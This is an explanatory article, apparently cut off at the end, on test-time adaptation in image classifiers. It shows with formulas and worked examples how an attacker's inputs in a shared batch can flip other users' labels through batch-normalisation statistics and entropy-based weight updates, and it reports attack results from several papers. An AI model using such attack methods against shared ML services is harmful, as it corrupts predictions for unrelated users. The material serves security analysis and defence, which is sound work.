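# Test-time adaptation as transductive learning, and the security risks that come with it

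## Inductive learning, transductive learning and test-time adaptation

A machine-learning classifier assigns labels to inputs, such as "truck" or "frog" to photographs. Its developers fit its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to a large set of labelled examples. Usually they then freeze the weights and apply the same model to every later input. Test-time adaptation (TTA) instead adjusts the trained model during deployment, using the unlabelled inputs it is about to classify. This often raises accuracy when those inputs differ from the training data, but it also means the label for one input can depend on which others arrived with it. An attacker who supplies some of those inputs therefore has a way to alter the predictions that other people get.

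### Learning a rule and labelling a given set

The distinction behind this dependence is older than deep learning. In *Noninductive Methods of Inference*, Vapnik (2006) separates two problems, which he had named inductive and transductive inference in the mid-1990s. In inductive inference, the learner uses labelled training examples to find a function, from an admissible set, whose expected error on new data is close to the lowest that the set allows. In transductive inference, the learner also has a list of unlabelled test points and must label them with as few errors as possible. An inductive learner produces one fixed rule for every possible input, whereas a transductive learner uses all the inputs at hand to predict their labels, going, in Vapnik's phrase, "from particular to particular".

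Exam marking is an everyday example. Suppose a teacher sets the pass mark at 50 in advance. A student with 52 passes, whatever the rest of the class wrote. Now suppose the teacher instead passes everyone who scores above the class average. If four students score 40, 45, 47 and 52, the average is 46 and the student with 52 still passes. If the student with 47 had scored 100, the average would have been 59.25 and the student with 52 would have failed with the same answers. Marking against the average corrects for an unexpectedly hard exam, which a fixed pass mark cannot do, but it also lets each student's score influence everyone else's result.

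Let h be the classifier and θ its parameters. An inductive prediction on the i-th test input is h(xᵢ; θ), where θ is fixed before any test input arrives. A transductive prediction on the same input is h(xᵢ; θ(x₁, …, xₙ)), where the parameters are a function of all n test inputs. Changing another test input xⱼ may therefore change θ, and so the predicted label of xᵢ.

Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston draw a similar contrast in *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions*. Their predictor takes the point of interest, the labelled training pairs and every test point as inputs. The conventional approach first estimates a function from the training pairs (the inductive step), then evaluates it at the points of interest (the deductive step). They compared a transductive method with ridge regression, a standard inductive technique, on a data set of Boston house prices. The transductive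 method's error fell as they increased the number of test points. Ridge regression's error did not change, because it fits its function using only the training pairs.

Vapnik's explanation of why unlabelled inputs help starts from the fact that the test set is finite. There are infinitely many functions on a continuous space, but they fall into finitely many groups, each made up of functions that label the training and test points identically. The learner only has to choose a group. Vapnik recommends the one that fits the training labels well and has the widest margin, which is the gap between the decision boundary and the nearest training or test point. Test points help with this choice, even without labels, because they show where the gaps in the data are.

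He also reports results from a 2001 drug discovery competition, in which entrants had to predict the bioactivity of 634 molecules after training on 1,909 others. The winner among 119 competitors using traditional approaches reached 68.1% accuracy. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, reached 74.5% in its inductive form and 82.3% in its transductive form. The method's inventor chose this favourable case, and he concedes that the transductive version leads to an optimisation problem that can have more than one solution, which makes a good one hard to find.

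### Which independence goes missing

The second teacher gives up functional independence, which a fixed model has because its output for each input depends on that input alone. Statistical independence is a different property, which concerns how the inputs were generated. Vapnik's definition of transduction assumes that the test points are statistically independent draws from a single distribution, but the answers still depend on one another because the procedure uses the points together.

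Predictions can also be functionally independent when the inputs are statistically dependent. Successive frames from a car's camera closely resemble each other, so they are far from statistically independent, but a frozen classifier labels each frame without using the others. Functional independence is the property that matters for security, and when test-time adaptation removes it, gathering inputs from unrelated people does not restore it.

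### Distribution shift and the corrupted-image benchmarks

TTA has the same form as transductive learning, but Vapnik's guarantees don't apply to it because his analysis assumes that training and test points come from the same distribution. People use TTA when that assumption fails because of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) mentions images from different cameras, road scenes from different cities and scans from imaging devices in different hospitals.

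Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, define the two main forms of distribution shift through the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation p(y | x) between an input and its label stays the same, as when photos of frogs are taken in fog but the correct label is still "frog". Under label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while each class looks as it did before, as when a disease becomes more common among the patients at a clinic. Real shifts often combine the two. Most work on TTA concerns covariate shift.

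The standard benchmarks are CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. Each applies artificial corruptions such as noise, snow and fog to the test images of a well-known data set, at severities from 1 to 5, and keeps the correct labels. Researchers train a source model (the model before any adaptation) on the uncorrupted data set and measure its accuracy on the corrupted version. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) used fifteen corruption types at severity 3. This gave them 150,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels for each of the two CIFAR sets, which have 10 and 100 classes, and 75,000 larger images for ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes.

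Domain adaptation, an older remedy for shift, usually needs the labelled source data and the unlabelled new data at the same time. TTA in its common form needs only the trained model and the new inputs, which is useful when, for example, a hospital cannot share patient records. Liang and colleagues call TTA a secure alternative for this reason. This protects the people in the training data, but not the people whose inputs the model later processes together.

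### The adaptation loop

Wu and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop over test batches, which are groups of inputs that the deployed model processes together. The version below adds the question of what happens between batches.

1. The system loads the source model.
2. A batch of unlabelled inputs arrives. In their experiments a batch held 200 images.
3. The system computes the mean and variance of the model's internal features over this batch and uses them in place of the values from training. This is test-time batch normalisation (TeBN), and some methods adapt nothing else.
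4. Other methods go on to change a small set of weights by a single gradient step. The step lowers a loss that needs no labels. The best-known method, TENT, lowers the entropy of the predictions, which makes them more confident.
5. The adapted model predicts labels for the whole batch and the system returns them.
6. Before the next batch, the system either resets the weights to those of the source model or keeps the changed ones.

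A fixed model only receives the inputs and performs the first and fifth steps, so grouping inputs into batches affects only computing efficiency. In TTA, the third and fourth steps make θ depend on the batch.

When Wu and colleagues ran six such methods, including TeBN and TENT, with no attacker present, accuracy rose above that of the unadapted source model by more than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, more than 10 on CIFAR-100-C and more than 12 on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C, the error rate after adaptation was still about 48% with TeBN and 45% with TENT. These results are from 2023, for convolutional networks of 26 and 50 layers and corruptions of medium severity, and they do not measure what the best methods can do now.

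Such a gain depends on the stream of inputs as well as on the method. Niu and colleagues note that adaptation through normalisation needs batches that represent the new conditions well. Small batches and highly correlated streams raise the risk of collapse, in which a model trained on its own predictions gets worse. Entropy minimisation in particular relies on confident predictions usually being correct, because its updates also reinforce the ones that are wrong.

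The field has grown well beyond these six methods. In late 2024, *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao, 2024) reviewed more than 400 papers. Niu and colleagues (September 2026) treat TTA as one part of a larger family of systems that improve while in use, with applications in language, robotics and healthcare as well as vision. They sort the methods partly by the signal that drives the update. This signal may be the model's confidence, agreement between its predictions on altered copies of an input, success at reconstructing a hidden part of the input, labels the model has guessed, or feedback from a tool or a user.

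The methods also differ in what they change. Some alter the input and leave the model alone; others adjust a few weights, a small added module or the whole network, or write to an external memory. Computing requirements explain part of this variety. On one common image model, TENT uses 5,165 megabytes of memory, compared with 832 for plain prediction, because it has to store intermediate values to compute gradients. This memory use has encouraged methods that adapt without gradients, either by trying small changes and keeping those that score well or by recalculating statistics.

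### How far test-time adaptation is transductive

Wu and colleagues classify TTA as a form of transductive learning. This is slightly too broad a description of the whole field, and they set the exceptions aside in a footnote.

Test-time adaptation is closest to transductive learning when the system has the entire test set in advance. Liang and colleagues call this test-time domain adaptation and define it as transductive, because the method may go through all the test data several times before it outputs any label. They state that when a method adapts to a single batch, its prediction for each input depends on the other inputs in that batch but not on other batches. This is transduction on a small scale, with a batch of 200 images as the given set.

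Some methods adapt to a single input. MEMO makes several altered copies of one image, averages the model's predictions over the copies, and adjusts the weights to make the averaged prediction more confident. It then classifies the image and restores the source weights. The prediction has the form h(xᵢ; θ(xᵢ)). The parameters change with each input, so the method does not apply one fixed rule, but the prediction for xᵢ does not depend on any other test input xⱼ.

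Vapnik had already described a similar procedure, directed ad hoc inference, which settles a general direction for the decision boundary during training and then sets a separate threshold for each test point. He places it between induction and transduction. MEMO works quite differently, but it belongs in the same intermediate position because it builds a rule for each input. For security, it belongs in the same category as the frozen model, because one user's input cannot affect another user's prediction. However, Wu and colleagues observe that single-input methods are usually less accurate than batch-wise ones, since one image provides less information about the new conditions than 200 do.

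The methods described so far start afresh after answering, but many others keep their changed weights. A system that does this is also an online learner, because it uses what it learned from earlier inputs when it labels later ones. This differs from transduction as Vapnik defined it, where the learner labels a given set and is finished. Inputs in a batch can affect each other's labels, but when weights carry over, an input from this morning can affect a label this afternoon and not the reverse, because the system has already returned the morning's answers.

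Niu and colleagues distinguish how much evidence goes into a single update from how long the result of that update lasts. Test-time training shows why this distinction is needed. The method gives the model an extra task, such as working out how far an image has been rotated, and adjusts the model on that task before it classifies the image. It usually works from one input and then resets the model, but Liang and colleagues also describe an online variant that keeps the changes from one input to the next. TENT updates the model batch by batch, and whoever deploys it can choose whether to reset the model.

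| Evidence for one update | State reset after the prediction | State kept for later inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One input | MEMO; test-time training in its usual form. No other input affects the prediction. | Test-time training in its online form. Earlier inputs affect the prediction. |
| A batch | TeBN; TENT with a reset after each batch. The rest of the batch affects the prediction. | TENT without resets. The rest of the batch and all earlier batches affect the prediction. |

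Functional independence holds only in the top left cell. TeBN appears beside it, under resetting, because it recomputes its statistics for each batch and does not change the weights. Some variants instead carry a running average of the statistics from batch to batch, so they belong on the right.

A prediction can depend on other test inputs even when the model's statistics and weights stay fixed. Niu and colleagues describe AdaNPC, a method that stores each test input's features with the predicted label and classifies later inputs by a vote among their nearest stored neighbours. LAME, which Liang and colleagues include in their survey, leaves the trained model unchanged and corrects its outputs so that inputs with similar features get consistent labels. A developer who checked only that the weights stayed frozen would wrongly conclude that LAME treats each input separately. It is safer to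 hold the source model and one input fixed, vary the other inputs, and see whether the output for the fixed input can change.

### Whose inputs share a batch

A batch-wise method becomes a security concern only when an attacker can get inputs into the batch, which is unlikely in some uses. The earliest work that Liang and colleagues trace, from 1998, adapted a speech recogniser to a new speaker using that speaker's own unlabelled recordings. If everything in the batch comes from one person, that person can spoil only their own predictions.

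Wu and colleagues consider a different situation, in which benign users and a malicious user submit data to the same system, which processes it in batches and adapts to each batch. To attack a fixed model, an attacker has to alter either the input to be misclassified (evasion) or the training data (poisoning). Here the attacker only has to submit inputs. The victim's image can be ordinary and protected from tampering throughout.

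Such mixing would arise wherever a shared service groups requests for processing. An image-recognition service might batch requests from different customers that arrive within a fraction of a second. A photo-sharing site might label the day's uploads in one overnight job. Both arrangements are harmless with a frozen model, but they become risky if the operator turns on batch-wise adaptation to handle a distribution shift without changing how requests are batched.

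Having a single owner does not always help, either. A spam filter that serves one person still processes messages from many senders, some of them hostile. The risk depends on who can write the inputs, and that may not be the person who runs the model or reads its output. Wu and colleagues tested their scenario on benchmark images, not on a live service, so their work shows what can happen in a mixed batch but not how often operators create one.

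An operator could keep users apart by adapting a separate copy of the model for each of them. Niu and colleagues make a similar recommendation, to reset state that belongs to one user or task, and warn that user-specific state may otherwise leak into other contexts. But separation reduces some of the benefit of adaptation. A single user may supply only a few inputs at a time, and Liang and colleagues note that methods that re-estimate normalisation statistics work less well on small batches. Pooling inputs from many users gives better estimates, but it also lets one user's inputs affect the estimates used for others.

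## How batch normalisation ties the predictions in a batch together

Pooling helps because a network's batch normalisation (BN) layers need good estimates of means and variances. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced these layers to speed up training, and they let an image classifier reach the same accuracy in one fourteenth of the steps. During training, BN makes the output for each image depend on the other images in its batch, a dependence that ordinary deployment removes and TeBN restores.

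### One formula, two sets of statistics

Each layer of an image classifier turns an input into many numbers called features. One feature might be large where the image contains a vertical edge, another where it contains fur. Take a single feature and let zᵢ be its value on the i-th input. BN replaces zᵢ with

yᵢ = γ (zᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ is a mean, σ² is a variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β during training, and they let it undo the normalisation where that helps. A convolutional layer computes the same feature at every position in an image, so there the mean and variance run over all positions as well as all images.

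During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch. For deployment, Ioffe and Szegedy fix them at values estimated from the training data, which turns the layer into a fixed linear function of zᵢ. They wanted a deployed model's output "to depend only on the input, deterministically".

TeBN goes back to using the batch. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, proposed it as a change to one line of code. For a test batch of n inputs, the layer uses

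μ = (z₁ + … + zₙ) / n

σ² = ((z₁ − μ)² + … + (zₙ − μ)²) / n

A small example shows why this helps under distribution shift. Suppose a feature had mean 0 and variance 1 in training, and fog halves every value and then adds 2. An image whose value would have been 1 in clear weather now has 2.5. Normalising with the training statistics leaves the value at 2.5, which is unusually high for the layers that follow. The foggy batch has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, so TeBN gives (2.5 − 2) / 0.5 = 1, the clear-weather value. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that normalising with the new statistics can remove a covariate shift if it changes only the means and variances of the features.

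TeBN does the same calculation whatever shifted the batch mean. If ten malicious images shifted it, TeBN subtracts their effect from every image in the batch, just as it would subtract the effect of fog.

### How much one input moves another's output

Wu and colleagues derive the size of this effect for a single linear layer. To keep the algebra short, set γ = 1 and β = 0 and ignore ε. Let t be the target, an input that the attacker wants the model to misclassify but cannot alter. Its output is a weighted sum of normalised features,

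f(xₜ) = Σⱼ wⱼ ẑₜⱼ + b, with ẑₜⱼ = (zₜⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

where j runs over the features. Now the attacker changes feature j of a different input, i. The target's own value zₜⱼ stays the same, but two other quantities in the formula move:

- The mean changes at the rate ∂μⱼ/∂zᵢⱼ = 1/n.
- The standard deviation changes at the rate ∂σⱼ/∂zᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ − μⱼ) / (nσⱼ), which equals ẑᵢⱼ/n.

Putting both into the derivative of f(xₜ) gives

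∂f(xₜ)/∂zᵢⱼ = −(wⱼ / (nσⱼ)) (1 + ẑₜⱼ ẑᵢⱼ)

(The last line of the derivation in Wu and colleagues' appendix has a minus sign inside the bracket. Differentiating their own starting formula gives a plus, and so do Ioffe and Szegedy's formulas for training.)

The weight wⱼ measures how much the classifier relies on feature j, so an attacker gains most by changing the features it relies on most. Because of the division by σⱼ, the same change has more effect on a feature that varies little across the batch. The 1 inside the bracket is the effect through the mean. Raising the malicious value raises the batch mean, which lowers the target's value relative to that mean.

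The product ẑₜⱼ ẑᵢⱼ is the effect through the variance. If the target and the malicious input both lie above the mean, raising the malicious value also increases the variance, which pulls the target further towards zero, so the two effects add. If the target is one standard deviation above the mean and the malicious input one below, the product is −1 and the effects cancel. If the target is exactly at the mean, only the effect through the mean remains.

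The factor 1/n appears because each input contributes one nth of the average. In a batch of 200, with wⱼ and σⱼ equal to 1, the target at 0.5 and the malicious input at 3, raising the malicious value by one unit lowers the target's output by only 0.0125. But an attacker who controls m inputs can push them all in the same direction, and their combined effect is roughly m/n times the effect a single input would have without the averaging. The attacker's share of the batch therefore matters more than the batch's size.

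In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) varied the batch size from 16 to 200 while keeping the malicious share at about 20%, and the attack succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials throughout. A bigger batch protects its users only if the attacker cannot add malicious inputs in proportion.

With training-time statistics, μⱼ and σⱼ are constants, so both rates are zero and the influence of one input on another disappears.

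### Two hundred values and one flipped label

The derivative describes small changes, but an attacker can make large ones. Suppose that in a batch of 200 inputs, one feature has 190 benign values, with mean 0 and variance 1, and ten malicious values of 11 each. The classifier outputs "truck" if the normalised value is positive and "frog" if it is negative. The target is one of the benign inputs, with a value of 0.5. Normalising it with the benign inputs alone leaves it at 0.5, so the classifier labels it "truck".

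With the malicious values in the batch, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The mean is (190 × 0 + 10 × 11) / 200 = 0.55.
2. The mean of the squares is (190 × 1 + 10 × 121) / 200 = 7. The variance is 7 − 0.55², or about 6.7, and the standard deviation is about 2.59.
3. The target's normalised value is (0.5 − 0.55) / 2.59, or about −0.02.

The label flips to "frog", although the attacker did not modify the target. In this example only the mean affects the label, since dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign. To flip a target at 0.5, the malicious values must add up to more than 100, so ten of them must average more than 10, or forty more than 2.5.

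The variance matters when the classifier's threshold is not zero. A benign input with value 3 stays positive under this attack, but its normalised value drops from 3 to about 0.95. If the threshold were 1, that input's predicted class would flip as well, which the shift in the mean alone would not have caused.

The attack also changes predictions for benign inputs it doesn't target. If the benign values follow a bell curve, about 40 of the 190 lie between 0 and 0.55, and all of them flip along with the target. Something similar happens in real networks. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) optimised malicious images to force a chosen label on selected images while leaving the predictions for all other images unchanged. They computed both goals on a copy of the source model that normalised the images together. The two goals conflicted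 in 99.9% of the optimisation steps.

The example makes the attacker's job look simpler than it is. It has one feature and one layer, its target sits close to the boundary, and the attacker sets the feature's value directly. A real attacker chooses pixels, which determine thousands of features at once. But thousands of features also give the attacker many more ways to reach a particular target, including some that affect the bystanders less.

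### How far one input can move the mean

Ten inputs are not strictly necessary. Park and colleagues prove that a single malicious value can move the mean of a batch as far as the attacker likes. The argument is short. Let S be the sum of the other n − 1 values, and let M be any number at all. If the attacker submits the value nM − S, the total becomes nM and the mean becomes M. (The median does not have this weakness, which is why Park and colleagues build a defence on it.)

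The theorem is about the mean, but BN also divides by the standard deviation, which the same outlier inflates. As one value grows without limit and the others stay fixed, the normalised value of every other input approaches −1/√(n − 1), which is about −0.07 for a batch of 200. So one input can move the mean without bound, but not another input's normalised value. It can still squeeze the normalised values of all the benign inputs together until the feature no longer tells them apart.

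Pixel values in real images are limited. Wu and colleagues keep every pixel of a malicious image between 0 and 1 so that it remains valid. If a BN layer worked directly on pixels, ten images out of 200 could shift the mean brightness by at most 0.05. Later features are weighted combinations of many earlier ones and can take a much wider range of values. That range depends on the trained weights, and some combinations of feature values do not correspond to any actual image.

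Multiple BN layers make the analysis harder still. A malicious image shifts the mean and variance in the first BN layer, which slightly changes the values of all 200 images. The second BN layer's statistics then shift partly because of the malicious image and partly because the benign images have already changed. This repeats down to the last layer, where the changed features produce changed class scores. Between the BN layers, weights of both signs and nonlinear functions can amplify the disturbance or cancel it. Attackers don't need a formula for the total effect, because software can compute the gradient through all the layers, but a defender who wants a guaranteed upper limit on the damage has a much harder problem.

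Measurements suggest that the disturbance builds up mainly in the deeper layers. Wu and colleagues compared the statistics with and without malicious images in all 53 BN layers of a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The difference was small in most layers and jumped in the last few, most of all in the 52nd. Park and colleagues plotted the features of individual images in a smaller network, ResNet-26. The features of malicious images overlapped with those of benign ones in the early layers and became outliers in the deeper ones. Such plots reduce many features to two dimensions, so they show that the groups separate but not by how much.

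Park and colleagues attribute the overlap in early layers to malicious images being almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones. That explanation is odd for their main experiments, because the attacker could change pixels freely. Whatever the cause, the ten values of 11 in the worked example represent a late layer better than an early one.

### Where the benefit comes from

In the methods tested so far, the shared statistics contribute most of the gain in accuracy, so an operator can't switch them off without losing most of that gain. Schneider and colleagues replaced the BN statistics of a ResNet-50 without changing any weights, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over all five severities, rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. They repeated the comparison on 25 image classifiers, and every one improved.

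Weight updates add comparatively little to this. In Wu and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10-C, the error rate was 10.7% with TeBN alone and 10.5% with TENT's weight update added. When they instead restored the training-time statistics in the five methods that update weights, accuracy fell by about 15% to 50% across the three benchmarks, which erased the gain from adaptation. They did not need to test TeBN this way, because without batch statistics it is just the source model.

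In this experiment, Wu and colleagues kept the learning rate and other settings that earlier work had used with batch statistics, so a method designed around fixed statistics might do better. But the methods people use rely on batch statistics to make adaptation worthwhile, and an attacker can shift those statistics.

A model can benefit from the statistics of current data without taking them from the batch it is labelling. Nado and colleagues noticed that predictions depend on the batch and treated this as a possible drawback, though not as a security problem. They stored the statistics of the first batch for each type and severity of corruption and reused them for every later batch, and performance dropped only marginally. An operator who collected that first batch from a trusted source would prevent one user's inputs from affecting another's predictions and keep most of the gain.

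Reusing statistics from a stored batch works less well outside a benchmark, where conditions can change without warning, such as when fog lifts, and leave the statistics out of date. If an attacker got malicious inputs into the stored batch, they would also harm predictions in every later batch that used it.

A model can also adapt its statistics to one image at a time, without a shared batch, much as MEMO adapts the weights. Schneider and colleagues blended the statistics of a single image with those from training and measured the mean corruption error, which is scaled so that AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. The error fell from 76.7 to 71.4, more than a third of the improvement when the model could use all the images with the same corruption, which lowered the error to 62.2.

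Some models gain little or nothing from adaptation. Schneider and colleagues tested a network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and adapting its statistics reduced the corruption error by only 0.1. For a larger version, the error rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also found that TeBN worsened the results of a model trained with 300 million extra images, probably because many of those images resembled the corrupted ones.

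TeBN also does not help with every shift. On ImageNet-v2, a newly collected test set of ordinary photographs, it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. An operator who switched on TeBN in cases like these would reduce accuracy while also letting one user's inputs affect another's predictions.

### Networks with many, few or no BN layers

Because the disturbance passes from one BN layer to the next, a network with more BN layers might be easier to attack. Wu and colleagues first proposed this after comparing three networks, each with 40 malicious images in a batch of 200. When they repeated the comparison with fewer malicious images, the pattern changed. The table gives the share of 750 CIFAR-10-C batches in which TeBN gave the target the wrong label chosen by the attacker.

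| Network | BN layers | 10 malicious images | 20 malicious images | 40 malicious images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26 | 28 | 25.9% | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 25 | 16.3% | 46.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-19 | 16 | 41.7% | 60.1% | 79.1% |

VGG-19 has the fewest BN layers of the three models and, as Wu and colleagues hypothesised, is the hardest to attack with 40 malicious images. But it is the easiest to attack with ten. They therefore narrowed their claim to say that more BN layers make a model more vulnerable once there are enough malicious images.

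The evidence for even the narrower claim is weak. The three networks also differ in width and in how their layers connect, and either difference could explain the pattern. On CIFAR-100-C with 20 malicious images, the attack succeeded more often against VGG-19 (71.6%) than against Wide ResNet-28 (64.8%), so the number of BN layers that counts as "enough" would have to differ between data sets. A proper test would vary the number of BN layers and keep everything else the same.

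What does make a clear difference is whether a network has BN layers at all. Several alternatives compute their statistics from one input at a time:

- Layer normalisation takes the mean and variance over all the features of a single input.
- Group normalisation splits those features into groups and normalises each group separately.
- Instance normalisation treats each feature separately and averages only over positions within one image.

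In each case, μ and σ² for the target do not depend on any other input, so the derivative above is exactly zero. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many recent image models, normally use layer normalisation, so one input cannot affect another's prediction through these statistics. The same is true of networks without normalisation layers, such as those trained with Fixup, which sets the initial weights so that training stays stable without normalisation.

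In two studies, networks without BN were less accurate on corrupted images than BN networks adapted at test time. Schneider and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and found a mean corruption error of 72.0 with Fixup and 72.4 with group normalisation. The BN version had an error of 76.7 with its training-time statistics and 62.2 after adaptation. Nado and colleagues found that instance normalisation gave better-calibrated confidence than TeBN on CIFAR-10-C but noticeably lower accuracy. These comparisons are from 2020 and concern convolutional networks, so they don't show that a modern transformer would gain anything from BN.

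Wu and colleagues' main attack works entirely through the shared statistics, so it has no effect on a model without BN layers. They note that an attacker has to use the weight update instead to attack such a model.

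## How weight updates carry one input's influence to others

Without BN layers, inputs can still affect one another if the model updates its weights. Every input passes through the same weights, so a change that one image causes also affects how the model labels the others.

### Losses that reinforce the current prediction

TENT calculates its loss from the model's predictions alone. Let p(k | xᵢ) be the probability that the model assigns to class k for input i. Wu and colleagues give TENT's loss as the average entropy over a batch of n inputs:

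L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ p(k | xᵢ) log p(k | xᵢ)

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. TENT lowers this loss by adjusting only the scales γ and shifts β of the BN layers.

Hard pseudo-labelling, another common method, takes the class ỹᵢ that the model considers most likely and treats it as the correct label:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(ỹᵢ | xᵢ)

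Both losses push the model further towards what it already predicts. This is easiest to see with two classes. Let the model compute a logit s, a score that is positive for "truck" and negative for "frog", and convert it into a probability of "truck", p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The entropy is H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is −s, and the derivative of p with respect to s is p(1 − p), so

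dH/ds = −s·p(1 − p)

Gradient descent changes s in proportion to s·p(1 − p), which always has the same sign as s, so s moves away from zero. A "truck" prediction therefore becomes more confident whether or not the image shows a truck. Hard pseudo-labelling also moves s away from zero, in proportion to 1 − p for a predicted truck and p for a predicted frog.

The two losses differ in which inputs affect the weights most. The gradient of the entropy loss with respect to s is zero at s = 0, is largest near s = 1.54, where the model is about 82% confident, and then shrinks. The gradient of the pseudo-label loss is largest for inputs on which the model is nearly undecided. Such an input barely changes the weights under TENT, but under hard pseudo-labelling it causes a large update in a direction that may be little better than chance.

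### The effect of one gradient step

Write aᵢ(θ) for the adaptation loss on input i, which needs no label. Write ℓⱼ(θ) for the loss on input j measured against its true label. The system cannot compute ℓⱼ, but it is what the user who submitted input j cares about. With learning rate η, the effect of one plain gradient step on ℓⱼ follows in three lines:

1. The step changes the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − (η/n) Σᵢ ∇aᵢ(θ).
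2. For a small step, the loss on input j changes by ℓⱼ(θ′) − ℓⱼ(θ) ≈ ∇ℓⱼ(θ) · (θ′ − θ).
3. Substituting the first line into the second gives ℓⱼ(θ′) − ℓⱼ(θ) ≈ −(η/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓⱼ(θ) · ∇aᵢ(θ).

Each term in the sum is an inner product, which measures how closely two gradients align. If the gradients of inputs i and j point the same way, the step that makes the model more confident about i also lowers the loss on j, and vice versa. If they point in opposite directions, the same step raises the loss on j. If they are perpendicular, input i has no first-order effect on j.

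An attacker therefore wants inputs whose adaptation gradients oppose the target's loss gradient. Because of the factor 1/n, the attacker's share of the batch matters here, as it does for the shared statistics. Similar images tend to have similar gradients, so an attack on one is likely to affect the others. Nguyen and Nguyen observe this spillover in earlier attacks, where forcing some inputs towards a label also moves similar benign inputs towards it, making that label conspicuously frequent. However, they attribute the link between inputs in their own attack to shared normalisation statistics, not gradients.

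The formula leaves out terms of order η². It also treats aᵢ as depending only on input i, which is true of a network without BN layers but only approximately true when TeBN is also running.

### Two confident trucks and a frog

Suppose the only adjustable weight is a bias b, which starts at zero and is added to every logit. One step of entropy descent then adds η times the batch average of s·p(1 − p) to b, where η is the learning rate, s is an input's logit and p is the sigmoid of s. Suppose also that two of the ten inputs in a batch are malicious, that both malicious inputs have a logit of 1.5, and that the contributions of the other eight, including the target, cancel out.

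1. A logit of 1.5 gives p ≈ 0.818 and p(1 − p) ≈ 0.149, so each malicious input contributes 1.5 × 0.149 ≈ 0.224.
2. The batch average is (2 × 0.224) / 10 ≈ 0.045.
3. With η = 2, the bias rises by about 0.09.
4. The target's logit goes from −0.05 to about +0.04, and its label flips from "frog" to "truck".

If the target really is a frog, the gradient of its loss with respect to b is about +0.49, while each malicious input has an entropy gradient of −0.224. The signs are opposite, so the target's loss rises. The general formula predicts a rise of 0.044, close to the exact figure of 0.045.

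The two malicious inputs don't have to look suspicious. Two ordinary photographs of trucks that the model recognises with 82% confidence would have the same effect. The bias also applies to everyone's inputs, so the model classifies any other frog with a logit between −0.09 and 0 as a truck.

The learning rate of 2 is unrealistically high. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) used 0.001 for one of the methods it attacked. At that rate, the two malicious inputs would move the bias by about 0.00004 per batch, and the attacker would need roughly 1,100 such batches to flip the target. A real network has thousands of adjustable weights that can act together, so a single step can do more than this one-bias example suggests. Still, one update usually has little effect, though many updates in the same direction can add up to a large one.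 Wu and colleagues could treat the weights as unchanged while crafting malicious images for a BN network, and their attack worked about as well as, or better than, it did when they simulated the weight update.

### Damage that outlasts the batch

Updates accumulate only if the system keeps the changed weights. An input can then harm later batches. Sorting users into separate batches doesn't isolate them if all the batches update the same model.

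If the system updates the weights before it labels the batch, as in Wu and colleagues' loop, a malicious input can affect both its own batch and later ones. According to Cong and colleagues, TENT saves computing time by labelling the batch and calculating the gradient in one pass, so the new weights first apply to the next batch. A malicious input then cannot affect its own batch through the weights, although it still can through the normalisation statistics. Updating after labelling is useful only if the system keeps the new weights for later batches.

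Park and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by comparing instant and cumulative attacks. In an instant attack, the malicious inputs appear in a single batch, after the model has adapted only to benign ones. In a cumulative attack, they appear in every batch from the first. With 40 malicious images in each batch of 200 from CIFAR-10-C, an attack meant to raise the error on all benign images left TENT with an error rate of 28.13% when instant and 35.70% when cumulative.

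Accumulated weight changes don't explain the whole gap of 7.6 points. TeBN carries nothing from one batch to the next, yet its error also rose, from 31.02% to 35.30%, so some other difference between the two experiments must account for part of the gap. Repetition made little difference to targeted attacks, whose success rate against TENT rose from 72.36% to 74.18%. Each batch had its own target and target label, so there was no particular reason to expect weight changes from earlier batches to help the attack on the next one.

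### Test-time poisoning

Cong and colleagues measured more directly how much damage stays in a model. Their attacker knows which TTA method the target uses but cannot see its weights, architecture or outputs. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar images, uses it to craft poisoned images and submits them to the target. The researchers then measured the target's accuracy on 1,000 benign images.

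They attacked four methods, with poisoned images to suit each:

- Against test-time training (TTT), which here uses the rotation task, the attacker adds a perturbation that makes the model misjudge an image's rotation at all four possible angles.
- DUA (dynamic unsupervised adaptation) takes no gradient steps. It keeps running normalisation statistics and moves them towards those of each new image. Random noise is enough to disrupt it, so the attacker needs no substitute model.
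- TENT receives images that maximise the entropy of the substitute's predictions.
- RPL (robust pseudo-labelling) uses a version of the pseudo-label loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The attacker reuses the images made for TENT.

The table shows one result for each method. The target was a ResNet-18 in every case except DUA's, where it was a ResNet-50.

| Method | State that carries the damage | Poisoned inputs | Benign test images | Fall in accuracy |
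|---|---|---|---|---|
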